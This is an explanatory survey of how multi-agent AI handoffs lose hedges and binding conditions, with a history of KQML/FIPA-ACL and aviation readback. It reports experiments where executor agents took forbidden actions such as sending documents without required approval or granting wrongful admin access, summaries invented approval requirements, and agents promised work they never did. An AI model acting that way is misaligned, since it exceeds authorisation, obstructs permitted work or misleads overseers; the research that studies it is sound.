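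Doubt can also disappear without any summarising. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that agents often hand over a decision with no record of how close it was. Suppose an agent is choosing among three search queries. In one case it gives them a 95%, 3% and 2% chance of being the best, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. Its uncertainty, measured by entropy, is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, almost the maximum for three options. The agent sends the first query both times, so the next agent receives the same text, treats the query as settled and builds on its results. The paper calls this confidence laundering, because a tentative choice becomes a firm premise.

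The argument is convincing for a search engine, which accepts only a query. It is weaker for agents that write prose, because the sender could add that two other queries were nearly as good. Shi, Zhang and colleagues agree that such notes help but expect them to lose detail, so they propose attaching part of the model's internal numerical state to the handoff instead.

The evidence for this proposal is weak. In one experiment, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters used web search to answer each question in a test set 20 times, and the researchers labelled it uncertain when its answers varied in meaning. Its internal state predicted this label better than the answer alone, a confidence score or a written description of its uncertainty did. The internal state holds some information about doubt that the text lacks, but the experiment doesn't show that another agent could use it well. The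 model would also be labelled certain if it gave the same wrong answer 20 times. In a separate comparison, several models were less overconfident when they received some indication of the previous agent's uncertainty, which supports passing on doubt in some form.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested how lost hedges affect decisions. Agents controlling access to a system received a false note about a user, Alice, who was entitled only to view files. When the note read "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. When the note described her as "probably" an admin, two Claude models granted none and the other three granted 24–40%.

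Some memory software removes hedges by itself. Two products, mem0 and LangMem, extract facts from conversations for agents to use later. In ten trials, both turned a hedged remark about Alice's promotion into a flat statement that she was an admin, while a store that kept the original words never did. In another test, Alice had been an admin but had lost the role in a session the software did not process. Agents then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other. The missing update probably mattered at least as much as the lost hedge, since even a carefully worded note would have been out of date. The scenarios are few and artificial.

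### Requirements that stay in the text but stop binding

A handoff can mention a requirement without conveying that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to send a document summary to a vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review first, and the approval is missing. A reviewer agent correctly reports that this blocks the task. The handoff then describes the approval as "a formality that will be completed after". The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but tries to send the summary anyway.

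The paper distinguishes information that is still available from information that still governs action. This handoff would pass a check for missing topics because it mentions the approval, but it omits the requirement to wait for that approval, even though nobody with authority has waived that requirement. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) had already named the wider problem "constraint drift", in which safety-critical limits lose their force over a whole run. Sun and colleagues study what happens to such limits at a single handoff.

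They divide a binding condition into four parts. The table shows these parts for the vendor case and for the two accounts that the payment partner needs in the software-release example.

| Part | Vendor document | Payment partner's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send it yet | Do not switch them off yet |
| Prerequisite | Security approval | The partner finishes its year-end check |
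| Responsible authority | Security reviewers | The engineer |
| Fallback | Request approval | Switch off only the other old accounts |

The main experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In each episode, a reviewer with the full record identified the unmet condition, a separate model call wrote the handoff, and an executor chose an action. The executor saw the handoff and the task but not the full policy. The reviewer was right in every episode and the real permissions never changed, so any weakening came from the handoff. A condition counted as weakened if the handoff reduced it to a caveat, postponed it, or left out a part the executor needed.

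| How the handoff treated the condition | Condition weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it over several hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left it to another owner | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited an earlier case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compressed it but kept the named fields | 27.8% | 0% |

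Compression damaged the most handoffs, but deferring the matter to someone else led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. A likely reason is that a summary with a missing part may still look incomplete or suggest caution, whereas a deferral gives the executor a reason to continue. In one example, the handoff passed on the duty to get approval without naming who should do it, and included a note that looked like permission.

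These percentages do not show how often ordinary handoffs weaken requirements. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers chose the transformations to stress the conditions. A single model call simulated the "several hops" by writing the whole sequence of stages. The researchers also instructed the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking. An executor that follows those instructions will usually go ahead once the handoff calls an approval a formality.

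Models also differed widely in how often they took forbidden actions. Across all conditions, including the direct copies, GPT-5.4-mini took none in 216 episodes, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took them in 58.3% of episodes when it reasoned before answering.

### How a correct action can hide a damaged handoff

Sun and colleagues then ran 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, through two executor setups. Without repair, the executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs and recognised the blocking condition in 6.2%. When the researchers restored all four parts, forbidden actions fell to zero and recognition rose to 99.2%.

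The stop status mattered most. In a related test with newly written handoffs, 81.2% of unrepaired runs ended in a forbidden action. Restoring only the prerequisite, such as the fact that an approval was missing, lowered this to 73.4%, while restoring only the stop status lowered it to zero. This fits the distinction between information that is available to an agent and information that governs its actions. However, the full repair did much more than restore four lost facts, since it also corrected the handoff's status fields and replaced its recommended action.

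Telling the executor to check for authorisation, without changing the handoff, also reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and a stricter instruction reduced them to zero. But 95.3% of the handoffs still contained a weakened condition, and a test that looked only at the final action would have missed almost all of these errors.

An error in a handoff can cause harm later, when another agent uses the same handoff. Suppose the planner's note describes the payment partner's accounts as probably unnecessary, but the data agent checks a permission list and leaves them active. The release succeeds, and the note stays in the project's files. A month later, a clean-up agent that doesn't check the list reads the note and deletes the accounts.

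### Permissions and requirements that the summary adds

Summaries can also introduce rules that never existed. When an agent's context window fills up, software often has the agent summarise its work, removes most of the history and has the agent continue from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared such summaries with a record of what each task allowed.

On new tasks, 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% by gpt-oss-20b contained a restriction that the record did not support. Unsupported permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because two AI readers examined only the summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged. The researcher had not tried to distort these summaries, unlike the handoffs in the previous experiment. However, they came from two small models, and the count covers only added rules.

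Some of the additions were misreadings. In one task, an agent asked for permission to publish to "release notes for version 4.2", and the system rejected the request because that target wasn't on its list. Publishing to the real target, "release-notes", needed no approval. The summary recorded the rejection as a sign that publishing required someone's approval, and the successor went looking for that approval.

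False permissions are more dangerous. In another task, a colleague approved a renaming and later withdrew his approval, but the summary said he had approved it with a condition. The successor carried out the renaming in two of four reruns, and in none when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler. Removing false permissions reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 reruns, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48.

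Removing unsupported restrictions made little difference in the main test, where successors still asked for confirmation in 119 of 148 runs, compared with 126 before. Changing the original instructions worked better. When the sentence "Some actions need approval" was replaced with a more specific one explaining where approval requirements come from, unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks. The vague sentence had probably caused many of the unsupported restrictions.

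### Summaries of summaries

A long job may pass through many handoffs, with each summary based on the previous one. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what is lost this way, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the player must work out that the brightness of two lamps shows how to set two dials. Players score from 0 to 5 in each attempt. A 300-character description can hold all of a game's rules, and models given one nearly always did well.

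One experiment compared a single agent that played eight attempts and remembered all of them with a chain of eight agents that played one attempt each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. All six models, including GPT-6 Astra, learned less in the chain. For most of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had done after four attempts. Depending on the model, 19% to 48% of what the single agent gained from experience was lost in the notes.

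Liu then separated the effects of changing the agent, shortening the record once, and shortening it repeatedly. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores in the last four attempts, on the ten games where its loss was largest.

| What the player had to work from | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
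| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier attempts | 4.24 |

Giving a new agent the full record did not lower the score. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered it by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note instead of the full record lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss of 2.59. The effect was smaller across all 56 games, where the chain of agents scored 3.77 and the single agent scored 4.41. Writing the notes from the full record raised the chain's score to 4.16.

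The notes agents passed on preserved fairly well what an agent had already worked out. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was correct in one note was also correct in the next 89% of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. An agent that sees a lamp blink once may not realise that the blink matters and so leave it out. The next agent sees a different pattern and has nothing to compare it with.

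The sender doesn't yet know what it needs to say, so clearer writing would not solve this problem. Asking the sender to list confirmed, rejected and open ideas made little difference. Allowing notes of up to 1,500 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for observations whose meaning is still unclear.

The games are artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses in real work would be the same size. *Handoff Debt* (2026) offers some evidence from programming agents that took over interrupted tasks. At 110 points where the work was still incomplete, successors that saw only the project's files solved 13.6–23.6% of tasks, depending on the models. With the most useful form of additional context, they solved 23.6–28.2%. Even an imperfect handoff can therefore be much better than none, since the files showed what the previous agent had changed but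 not what it had tested or why it had made the change.

### Messages that arrive incomplete

In the studies so far, an agent or a memory product wrote the damaged text. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, instead damaged messages on their way to the receiver. Their software dropped or delayed some messages, replaced some with old ones, and changed or removed part of the content of others. They ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks, including web shopping, programming and office work.

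These faults occur in delivery rather than interpretation, since an agent that receives half a message may understand that half perfectly. Of 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning they produced no immediate error signal. The silent share was 76.2% when part of the content was missing and 26.3% when the content had changed. When the final handoff of evidence never arrived or missed its deadline, no failures were silent, because the workflow was waiting for it.

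Prose makes missing content hard to notice. Suppose the planner writes, "Switch off accounts with no login for 90 days. Keep the two that the payment partner needs." If the second sentence is lost, the first is still a complete and sensible instruction. Software can reject a form with an empty "exceptions" field, but it can't detect that a paragraph is missing a sentence.

Named fields help only if something checks them. In one run, a message lost three required pieces of evidence but was still readable, and the verifying agent accepted it. The final answer happened to be correct, and the run counted as a failure only because the evidence was missing. Some of the silent failures were therefore less serious than a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues did not compare prose with structured messages, so they can't say how many of the failures were due to prose.

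The layout of the workflow greatly affected how many tasks were completed when faults occurred. In the sequential design, a worker sent its evidence to a verifier, which passed it to the agent making the final decision. The "flat" design added a direct route from the worker to the deciding agent. When faults occurred, the flat design completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential design and 3.2% for one built around a supervisor. In a matched set of runs, switching to the flat design recovered 19.3–27.0% of failures, while switching to a different model recovered at most 4.5%.

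The second route helped because it carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. If the worker's original instructions were lost, there was no evidence to send by either route, and the advantage almost vanished. The overall success rates also depend on where the researchers placed the faults. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main comparison affected the last handoff of evidence, which is where the second route helps.

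The worker could sometimes recover lost information without a second route. In website administration tasks, it read tables repeatedly, so it could get a missing result from a later reading. Such a result was lost in 110 runs with one model. The worker received another table in 82 of those runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed.

In a matched comparison, the flat design cut total failures from about 95% of runs to 32%, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%. Just over half of the remaining failures were silent. Nearly all of these involved missing or altered content, and a second copy does not help much if the deciding agent accepts the damaged one.

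A second copy also has to come from an undamaged source. When the same corruption affected every route, neither design succeeded in any of 18 runs, even with checks in place. Asking the source for the information again helped only if the new copy arrived intact. An independent source also helped Kwon's access-control agents. Three models that could check the false note about Alice against a staff directory never granted access wrongly. The directory in that test was always correct, but it would have given no protection if its entry had been copied from the same false note.

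## KQML and FIPA-ACL, the earlier formal languages for agent messages

When one agent hands off a task to another, the receiver may not be able to tell whether a requirement in the message is an order, a report or a suggestion. In the 1990s, researchers building software agents tried to remove this ambiguity by labelling every message with the act it performs, such as requesting, informing or refusing. The two main languages they used were KQML and FIPA-ACL. These agents were hand-written programs without language models, so their difficulties did not come from a model reading carelessly.

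### Speech acts

The labels come from the philosophy of language. The British philosopher J. L. Austin argued in lectures published in 1962 that people use sentences to do things as well as to describe them. Someone who says "I promise to pay you back" makes a promise by saying it. In 1969 the American philosopher John Searle developed this into a general theory that separates what a sentence is about from what the speaker does with it. "The accounts are off", "Are the accounts off?" and "Switch the accounts off" are about the same accounts, but the first is a statement, the second a question and the third an order.

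Computer scientists then turned speech acts into steps that a program could plan. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) set out a version that Cohen and Perrault published in 1979. Before making a request, the speaker must want the action, believe that the hearer can do it, and believe that the hearer thinks so too. The request's only effect is that the hearer believes the speaker wants the action, and the hearer still decides whether to do it.

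### KQML and its three layers

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a US defence research programme that began around 1990 and aimed to let separately built expert systems share their knowledge. Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994), in *KQML*, divide a message into three layers:

- The content layer holds the information itself, in whatever formal language the two programs use.
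- The message layer holds the performative, a label that states what the message does. It can also name the content's language and its ontology, which is a set of agreed definitions for the terms in the content.
- The communication layer holds the sender, the receiver and an identifier for the message.

*Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) gives an example in which an agent called joe asks a stock server for the price of an IBM share. Joe's message has the performative `ask-one`, the content `(PRICE IBM ?price)` and the ontology `NYSE-TICKS`. The server replies with the performative `tell` and the content `(PRICE IBM 14)`. KQML software delivers both messages without interpreting their content.

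The designers deliberately left the content language open. Mayfield, Labrou and Finin (1996), in *Evaluation of KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, point out that a single content language would allow a smaller set of performatives, because the content could carry more of the meaning. But they considered it a heavy constraint to make every application use that language.

Labrou and Finin (1997), in *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification*, list 36 performatives, some of which separate meanings that a single English sentence can carry. "I don't think anyone needs these accounts" can mean that the speaker has no record of anyone needing them, or has grounds to believe nobody does. A KQML agent would use `untell` in the first case and `deny` in the second. The lead agents failed to make a similar distinction when they reported documents as "not provided" that they had never asked for.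 KQML also separates `error`, for a malformed message, from `sorry`, for a message the agent understood but cannot answer more helpfully.

### FIPA-ACL's fields, acts and protocols

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities registered in Geneva, developed a second language with nearly the same syntax and a more formal definition. In its *ACL Message Structure Specification*, FIPA (2002) lists 13 message fields:

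| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Kind of act | performative |
| Participants | sender, receiver, reply-to |
| Content | content |
| How to read the content | language, encoding, ontology |
| Control of the conversation | protocol, conversation-id, reply-with, in-reply-to, reply-by |

The only mandatory part of a FIPA-ACL message is the performative, which names the type of communicative act. The *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) defines 22 acts, most of them built from four basic ones: inform, request, confirm and disconfirm. A yes-or-no question, for example, is a request that the receiver inform the sender whether a statement is true. An agent that claims to follow the standard doesn't have to support every act, but it must support `not-understood`.

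FIPA also defined interaction protocols, which fix the order of messages in common exchanges such as requests and auctions. It warned developers that relying only on the formal meanings of the acts, without such a protocol, is "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

### The test-accounts instruction as a formal request

The planner's instruction from the software-release example was "Remove the old test accounts before the release if that is likely to be safe." A direct translation of its first part into FIPA-ACL might look like this:

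```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name planner)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name data-agent))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name data-agent)
       (remove old-test-accounts)))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology customer-database
  :protocol fipa-request
  :conversation-id release-7)
```

The label makes clear whether the planner is giving an order or asking a question, which the English did not. If the planner wanted only an opinion on safety, it would have to send `query-if` instead.

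The condition "if that is likely to be safe" needs a different act, `request-when`, which FIPA defines as asking the receiver to perform an action when it comes to believe that a stated condition holds. The planner would therefore be leaving the data agent to judge whether the condition holds, which the English sentence did not make clear. The deadline would also have to go in the content, because the `reply-by` field sets the latest time for a reply, not for the work.

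The *Request Interaction Protocol Specification* (FIPA, 2002) limits how the data agent can respond. It either refuses or agrees, and it can skip the agreement message if the job is quick. Once it has agreed, it must report failure or success. It can send `not-understood` at any point.

| Reply | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `agree` | The agent intends to do it, possibly once a condition holds | It will start after tonight's backup |
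| `refuse` | The agent has not done it and cannot, for a stated reason | It lacks permission to change accounts |
| `not-understood` | The agent did not understand the message and has done nothing | It does not know the ontology `customer-database` |
| `failure` | The agent tried and did not succeed | The database rejected the command |
| `inform` | The agent has done it, and may add the result | A list of the accounts it removed |

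These replies are more informative than "Done, old test accounts removed", and a program can tell them apart without interpreting any prose. They still don't show whether the agents understood `remove` in the same way. If the planner means switching the accounts off and the data agent's code deletes them, the request and the reply that the work is done are both still valid. FIPA's `agree` message repeats the requested action, but in the same symbols, so the repetition would match the request whatever the data agent took them to mean.

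The request protocol also has no reply for asking a clarifying question such as "delete or switch off?". The data agent would have to open a separate exchange with a query. The closest reply is `not-understood`, but it may end the conversation and void anything the agents had agreed. There is no good reply either for an agent that could remove the accounts but thinks that would be a mistake, because `refuse` formally means that the action is not feasible.

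### What "inform" means

FIPA defined each act by the conditions under which an agent may perform it and the effect the agent hopes to achieve. For `inform`, where agent i tells agent j that statement φ is true, the definition is:

⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩

Precondition: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)

Intended effect: B_j φ

B_i φ means that agent i believes φ. Bif_j φ means that j believes either φ or its opposite. Uif_j φ means that j is uncertain but considers one of the two more likely. The precondition therefore requires the sender to believe the statement and not to believe that the receiver already has a view on it, even an uncertain one. The sender also intends the receiver to believe the statement. FIPA does not guarantee this effect, which depends on how far the receiver trusts the sender.

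Suppose φ is the statement that a payment partner needs two of the accounts. The planner believes φ and has no reason to think the data agent has a view on it, so it may send `inform`. If the planner knew the data agent was unsure, it would use `confirm`. If it thought the data agent believed nobody needed the accounts, it would use `disconfirm` to contradict that belief.

The definition would prevent agents from losing or distorting some hedges when they hand off information. An agent that only considers φ likely doesn't satisfy B_i φ, so it is not allowed to state φ as a fact. It can only inform the receiver that it considers φ more likely than not. FIPA also distinguishes two ways of relaying another agent's statement. In the strong form, the relaying agent must believe the statement before passing it on. In the weak form, it reports only that the original sender wants the receiver to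 be informed of the statement. An agent that followed these rules could not present another agent's guess as its own finding.

Other consequences are less helpful. Taken literally, the precondition forbids reminders, since the sender of a reminder believes the receiver already knows. Yet a reminder can be useful to an agent whose context window has filled with other material. The definition also restricts what an agent may send but never requires it to send anything, so a planner that leaves out the payment partner breaks no rule. Finally, the definition assumes that agents are sincere. FIPA noted that an agent might want to be insincere, for example to protect confidential information, but declared such cases outside the scope of the standard.

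### No one can check a program's beliefs

Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether an independent observer could determine that an agent respects a language's definitions. For `inform`, the observer would have to show that the program believes φ whenever it sends an `inform` message with content φ. Checking the message's brackets and field names is easy, but Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, argues that nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of FIPA's kind to an arbitrary program. FIPA acknowledged in its standard that it had not solved the problem of testing whether agents conform.

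Wooldridge proposed replacing belief with a notion of knowledge that depends only on a program's states:

Agent i knows φ in state g if φ is true in every state g′ that looks the same to i as g.

Two states look the same to an agent if its memory and its position in the program are identical in both. If the data agent's memory would be the same whether or not a payment partner needs the accounts, the agent doesn't know that they are unneeded, so it isn't allowed to inform anyone that they are. Heng's test for whether an agent has enough information to act on, described earlier, rests on the same idea. For a small program whose code is available, an auditor can in principle prove that every `inform` states something the agent knows. Wooldridge presented the language as a proof of concept, with only four performatives.

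This solution transfers poorly to language models. An auditor can't realistically prove what a large model will write in every context, and companies rarely open their agents to each other for inspection. Asking a model what it believes only produces another message. In the vending-machine simulations by Li and colleagues, full logs were sometimes not enough to distinguish poor record-keeping from misrepresentation.

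In the late 1990s, other critics of FIPA's approach proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. For example, a seller's agent that quotes a price commits to honour it if the buyer accepts in time. Anyone who can read the messages can check whether the agent kept that commitment, without knowing what it believed or how its code works. Companies can therefore keep their agents' designs secret and still hold each other to the rules.

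The difference is clearest for promises. In FIPA-ACL, `agree` only informs the receiver that the sender currently intends to do something, so an agent that agrees sincerely and later drops the plan has not violated the definition. Under a commitment-based definition, it has broken an obligation unless the other party released it. In many CooperBench failures, agents promised a change and then did not make it.

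Commitments work less well for statements of fact. The sender becomes answerable for the truth of its statement, but someone still has to check whether it is true. The parties also need a record that both accept, which is the problem that *From Conversations to Commitments* addresses. And the wording of a commitment can be ambiguous. If the data agent commits itself to "remove" the accounts and deletes them, the data agent and the planner can disagree about whether it kept its promise.

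### Dialects and missing definitions

KQML also had a more practical problem. Labrou and colleagues reported that, after eight years of use, different KQML implementations generally could not work together. The language was usable within a single project, since Finin's group had written fully interoperable versions in Lisp and C. But no official body maintained the specification, and research groups used different naming schemes, slightly different syntax and their own supporting services. Labrou and colleagues thought the main reason was that no group gained much from making its agents compatible with another's.

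Even the basic labels had different meanings in the two languages. Labrou and Finin's formal definition of `tell` in KQML requires the sender to know that the receiver wants the information, so an agent cannot volunteer a fact unless its designers add a separate performative for that purpose. In FIPA-ACL, `inform` has no such condition. A planner could use `inform`, but not `tell`, to send the data agent an unrequested warning about the payment partner, although most programmers would treat the two as synonyms. Because of such differences, Labrou and colleagues concluded that exact translation between the two languages was impossible in general.

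FIPA's own documents, published on the same day in 2002, differ slightly on `cancel`. In the library of acts, `cancel` means only that the sender no longer wants the action, and a sender that wants the receiver to stop must request that separately. In the request protocol, it means roughly that the parties should end the interaction. A data agent that receives `cancel` halfway through deleting accounts is therefore being asked to end the interaction under the second definition but not under the first.

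Labrou and colleagues replied that the dispute over formal meaning mattered less in practice than it seemed, because programmers mainly needed ways to register agents, find other agents and exchange messages. They also expected programmers whose agents had no explicit beliefs or intentions to follow their own intuitive understanding of the labels. This is probably what happened in much of the software. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, written for a Java toolkit that many developers used to build FIPA agents, states that the toolkit did not explicitly take the formal meanings into account. The add-on was meant to change that, for instance by blocking an `inform` message whose content was an action instead of a statement. Without such checks, the meaning of `inform` in effect depended on how each programmer understood the English word.

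Agents also had to agree on what the terms inside the content meant, and neither language defined those terms. Finin and colleagues expected many ontologies, one for each field of work, instead of a single shared one. FIPA included an optional field for naming the ontology, and noted in its description of the content field that sender and receiver might interpret some expressions differently. For the test accounts, someone would still have had to define `remove` and `old-test-accounts` and make sure that both agents' code followed the definitions.

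This part of the work also took the most effort, because it had to be redone for each new field. A single standard could cover the performatives, since there are only a few dozen kinds of act, but there is no limit to what agents may want to request or report.

### What A2A and MCP standardise

Today's agent protocols cover much of what the outer layers of KQML and FIPA-ACL covered. A2A, the protocol for delegating work between agents, reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August. Besides the messages and tasks described earlier, it standardises the agent card, which gives an agent's identity, abilities, address and login method, and the artifact, which is whatever a task produced.

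A2A's messages have no standard field for the performative. Some of that information appears instead in the state of the task, and *A2A Protocol*, a set of notes on the standard, lists states that match most of FIPA's replies:

| FIPA-ACL reply | Closest A2A task state |
|---|---|
| `agree` | Submitted or working |
| `refuse` | Rejected |
| `not-understood` | No direct match |
| `failure` | Failed |
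| `inform` that the work is done | Completed, with any output as an artifact |

A2A improves on the FIPA request protocol in one respect. Its "input required" state lets the data agent ask "delete or switch off?" and continue the same task once it has the answer. But the agent enters this state only if it notices the ambiguity.

The states cover the receiver's side of the exchange better than the sender's. The standard fields don't specify whether the planner's first message is an order, a question or a passing remark, so the data agent has to work this out from the text. A2A specifies less than KQML did in this respect. It also avoids the verification objection, because it defines states by the task's progress and not by what agents believe. But "completed" is still the agent's own report, and an agent that deleted the accounts would use the same state as one that switched them off.

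Discovery in A2A also relies on prose. An A2A agent's card describes its skills in text and tags, and other agents read it to choose a partner. A card that lists "account clean-up" leaves open whether the clean-up includes deletion. A KQML agent could advertise the exact form of message it was willing to process, including the ontology.

Changes between versions of A2A have already produced something like KQML's dialects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's comparison of the versions, the location of the agent card and the names of commands and task states have all changed since 2025. Companies that upgrade at different times can end up with agents on both versions, and their software has to translate between them. These mismatches are easier to deal with than two agents interpreting "remove" differently, because a program that receives an unknown command name usually reports an error.

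The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs. A tool for disabling accounts could have one field for the number of days without a login, where the planner would enter 90, and another for the two accounts to keep. A tool call is always a request to run the tool, so the kind of act is rarely in doubt. But the model learns what the tool does mainly from its name and description. If the description is "removes inactive accounts", the model may not know whether the accounts' data will be kept, even if the schema requires the number of days to be a whole number.

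There is little evidence on whether explicit performatives would help language-model agents. In the CooperBench comparison described earlier, removing formal commands for sending and answering requests had no clear effect on success, but the sample was small and the agents could still write to each other in prose. Still, the design of the older languages gives reason to expect this result on tasks where both agents know they are exchanging plans and requests, and most failures concern what the code should do.

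Language models also change what happens when a definition is missing. A FIPA agent had no code for an unfamiliar term and would normally reply `not-understood`, which stopped the work but alerted the sender to a problem. A language model that receives `(remove old-test-accounts)` without an ontology can choose a plausible action from the English words. This saves developers much of the work of writing definitions, but it also means the data agent can delete the accounts without noticing anything unclear in the message.

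## Readback, standard phrases and structured handoffs in aviation and medicine

KQML and FIPA-ACL replaced sentences with formal messages. Pilots and hospital staff still speak in ordinary language, but they follow rules about which words to use, what a message must include and how the receiver confirms it. Developers could adopt such rules for agents without inventing a new language, if the rules work for reasons that also apply to language models.

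### The readback loop in air traffic control

An exchange between a controller and a pilot has four steps:

1. The controller calls the aircraft by its call sign (its name on the radio) and gives an instruction, such as "climb to flight level 250", which is about 25,000 feet.
2. The pilot repeats the instruction and adds the call sign. This is the readback.
3. The controller compares the readback with the instruction.
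4. If the pilot said 350, the controller corrects the error and the pilot reads the instruction back again.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the basic rules for readback. *Read-back or Hear-back* quotes its definition, in which the receiver repeats the message "or an appropriate part thereof" to confirm that it arrived correctly. Pilots must read back the parts that matter for safety. Australia's regulator, CASA, includes among these route clearances, altimeter settings, and any instruction to enter, cross, land on or hold short of a runway.

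Controllers must in turn listen to the readback and correct any errors. *Importance of ATC Readback and Hearback* (2025), which Pakistan presented to an ICAO meeting, includes a checklist for auditing both duties from recordings. An inspector notes whether the pilot read each item back, whether the readback was correct, and what the controller did about any error. Unlike FIPA's definition of `inform`, these rules can be checked without knowing what anyone believed.

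Under ICAO standards, pilots and controllers must use a standard phrase wherever one exists, and may use plain language only when no standard phrase will serve. The training site Learn ATC teaches students to repeat instructions exactly, without paraphrasing or summarising them.

In practice, controllers do not always require exact readbacks. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, examined 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at New York's Kennedy airport. The controllers often accepted readbacks that reordered or omitted items. In one case the pilot omitted a right turn, possibly because the rest of the readback made the route obvious.

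### Tenerife, where the readback was correct

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. Low cloud hid the runway from the tower. A KLM aircraft was waiting at one end to take off while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing along the same runway.

The KLM copilot told the tower that the aircraft was ready for take-off and waiting for its clearance. The controller replied with a route clearance, which tells a crew where to fly once airborne but does not permit take-off, though this one included the words "right turn after takeoff". According to the transcript in the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, the copilot read the route back correctly and added that they were "now at takeoff". The captain released the brakes while the copilot was still speaking.

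The controller thought the copilot meant that the aircraft was in position for take-off. He said "Okay", paused, and told the KLM crew to stand by. At that moment the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway, and the two transmissions interfered. When Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the recording together, hardly any of them understood the copilot's phrase to mean that the KLM aircraft was taking off.

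Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) concludes that the fundamental cause of the accident was the captain's takeoff without clearance. It lists "inadequate language" as a contributing factor, along with the weather, the overlapping transmissions and the captain's worry about exceeding his legal working hours. The ambiguous phrase therefore did not set off the accident, but a clear one would have given the controller a chance to prevent it.

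The copilot repeated every item of the route correctly, but according to the FAA account, the crew mistook the route clearance for permission to take off. Repeating the content could not reveal this error because the crew had misunderstood what kind of message they had received, as when a data agent mistakes a question for an order.

Repetition also failed to settle where Pan Am should leave the runway. The controller had said to take the third exit on the left. The crew asked him to confirm "the third intersection", and he counted "one, two, three" for them. They were still unsure which exits he was counting, and they passed the one he meant. Asking whether he meant taxiway C-3 or C-4 would have settled it. The Spanish report considers this error less important, because Pan Am never said it had left the runway.

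The investigators recommended keeping the word "take-off" out of route clearances and leaving time between the route clearance and the take-off clearance. Standard phraseology now reserves "take-off" for giving or cancelling a take-off clearance and uses "departure" elsewhere.

### Avianca 52 and the word "priority"

On 25 January 1990, Avianca flight 52 from Colombia ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. Bad weather had forced it to circle on three occasions, for a total of 77 minutes. NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), the official US accident report, shows that the message about the fuel shortage became less urgent at several points.

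During the third hold, the first officer told the controller, "I think we need priority". He said they could wait about five minutes, then added that they no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston, their alternate airport. A second controller was already telephoning the next control facility and did not hear the part about Boston. He told a controller there only that the flight could hold for five more minutes. The controllers at that facility therefore treated it as a routine arrival and had it fly a full circle to create space between aircraft.

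After a failed landing attempt, the captain told the first officer in Spanish to say that they had an emergency. The first officer instead told the tower that they would try again and were "running out of fuel". When the captain asked whether he had passed on the message, the first officer said yes. A controller later proposed a route that would take them 15 miles away before turning back, and asked whether that was fine for their fuel. The first officer replied, "I guess so," and the engines began to fail about six minutes later.

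The controllers and the pilots both had reasonable grounds for how they understood "priority". Controllers told the investigators that they would have responded immediately to "emergency" or "Mayday", but that "priority" did not require any particular response. An Avianca captain testified that training at Boeing had given the airline's instructors the impression that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers. Boeing's bulletins also advised crews with very little fuel to request "priority handling".

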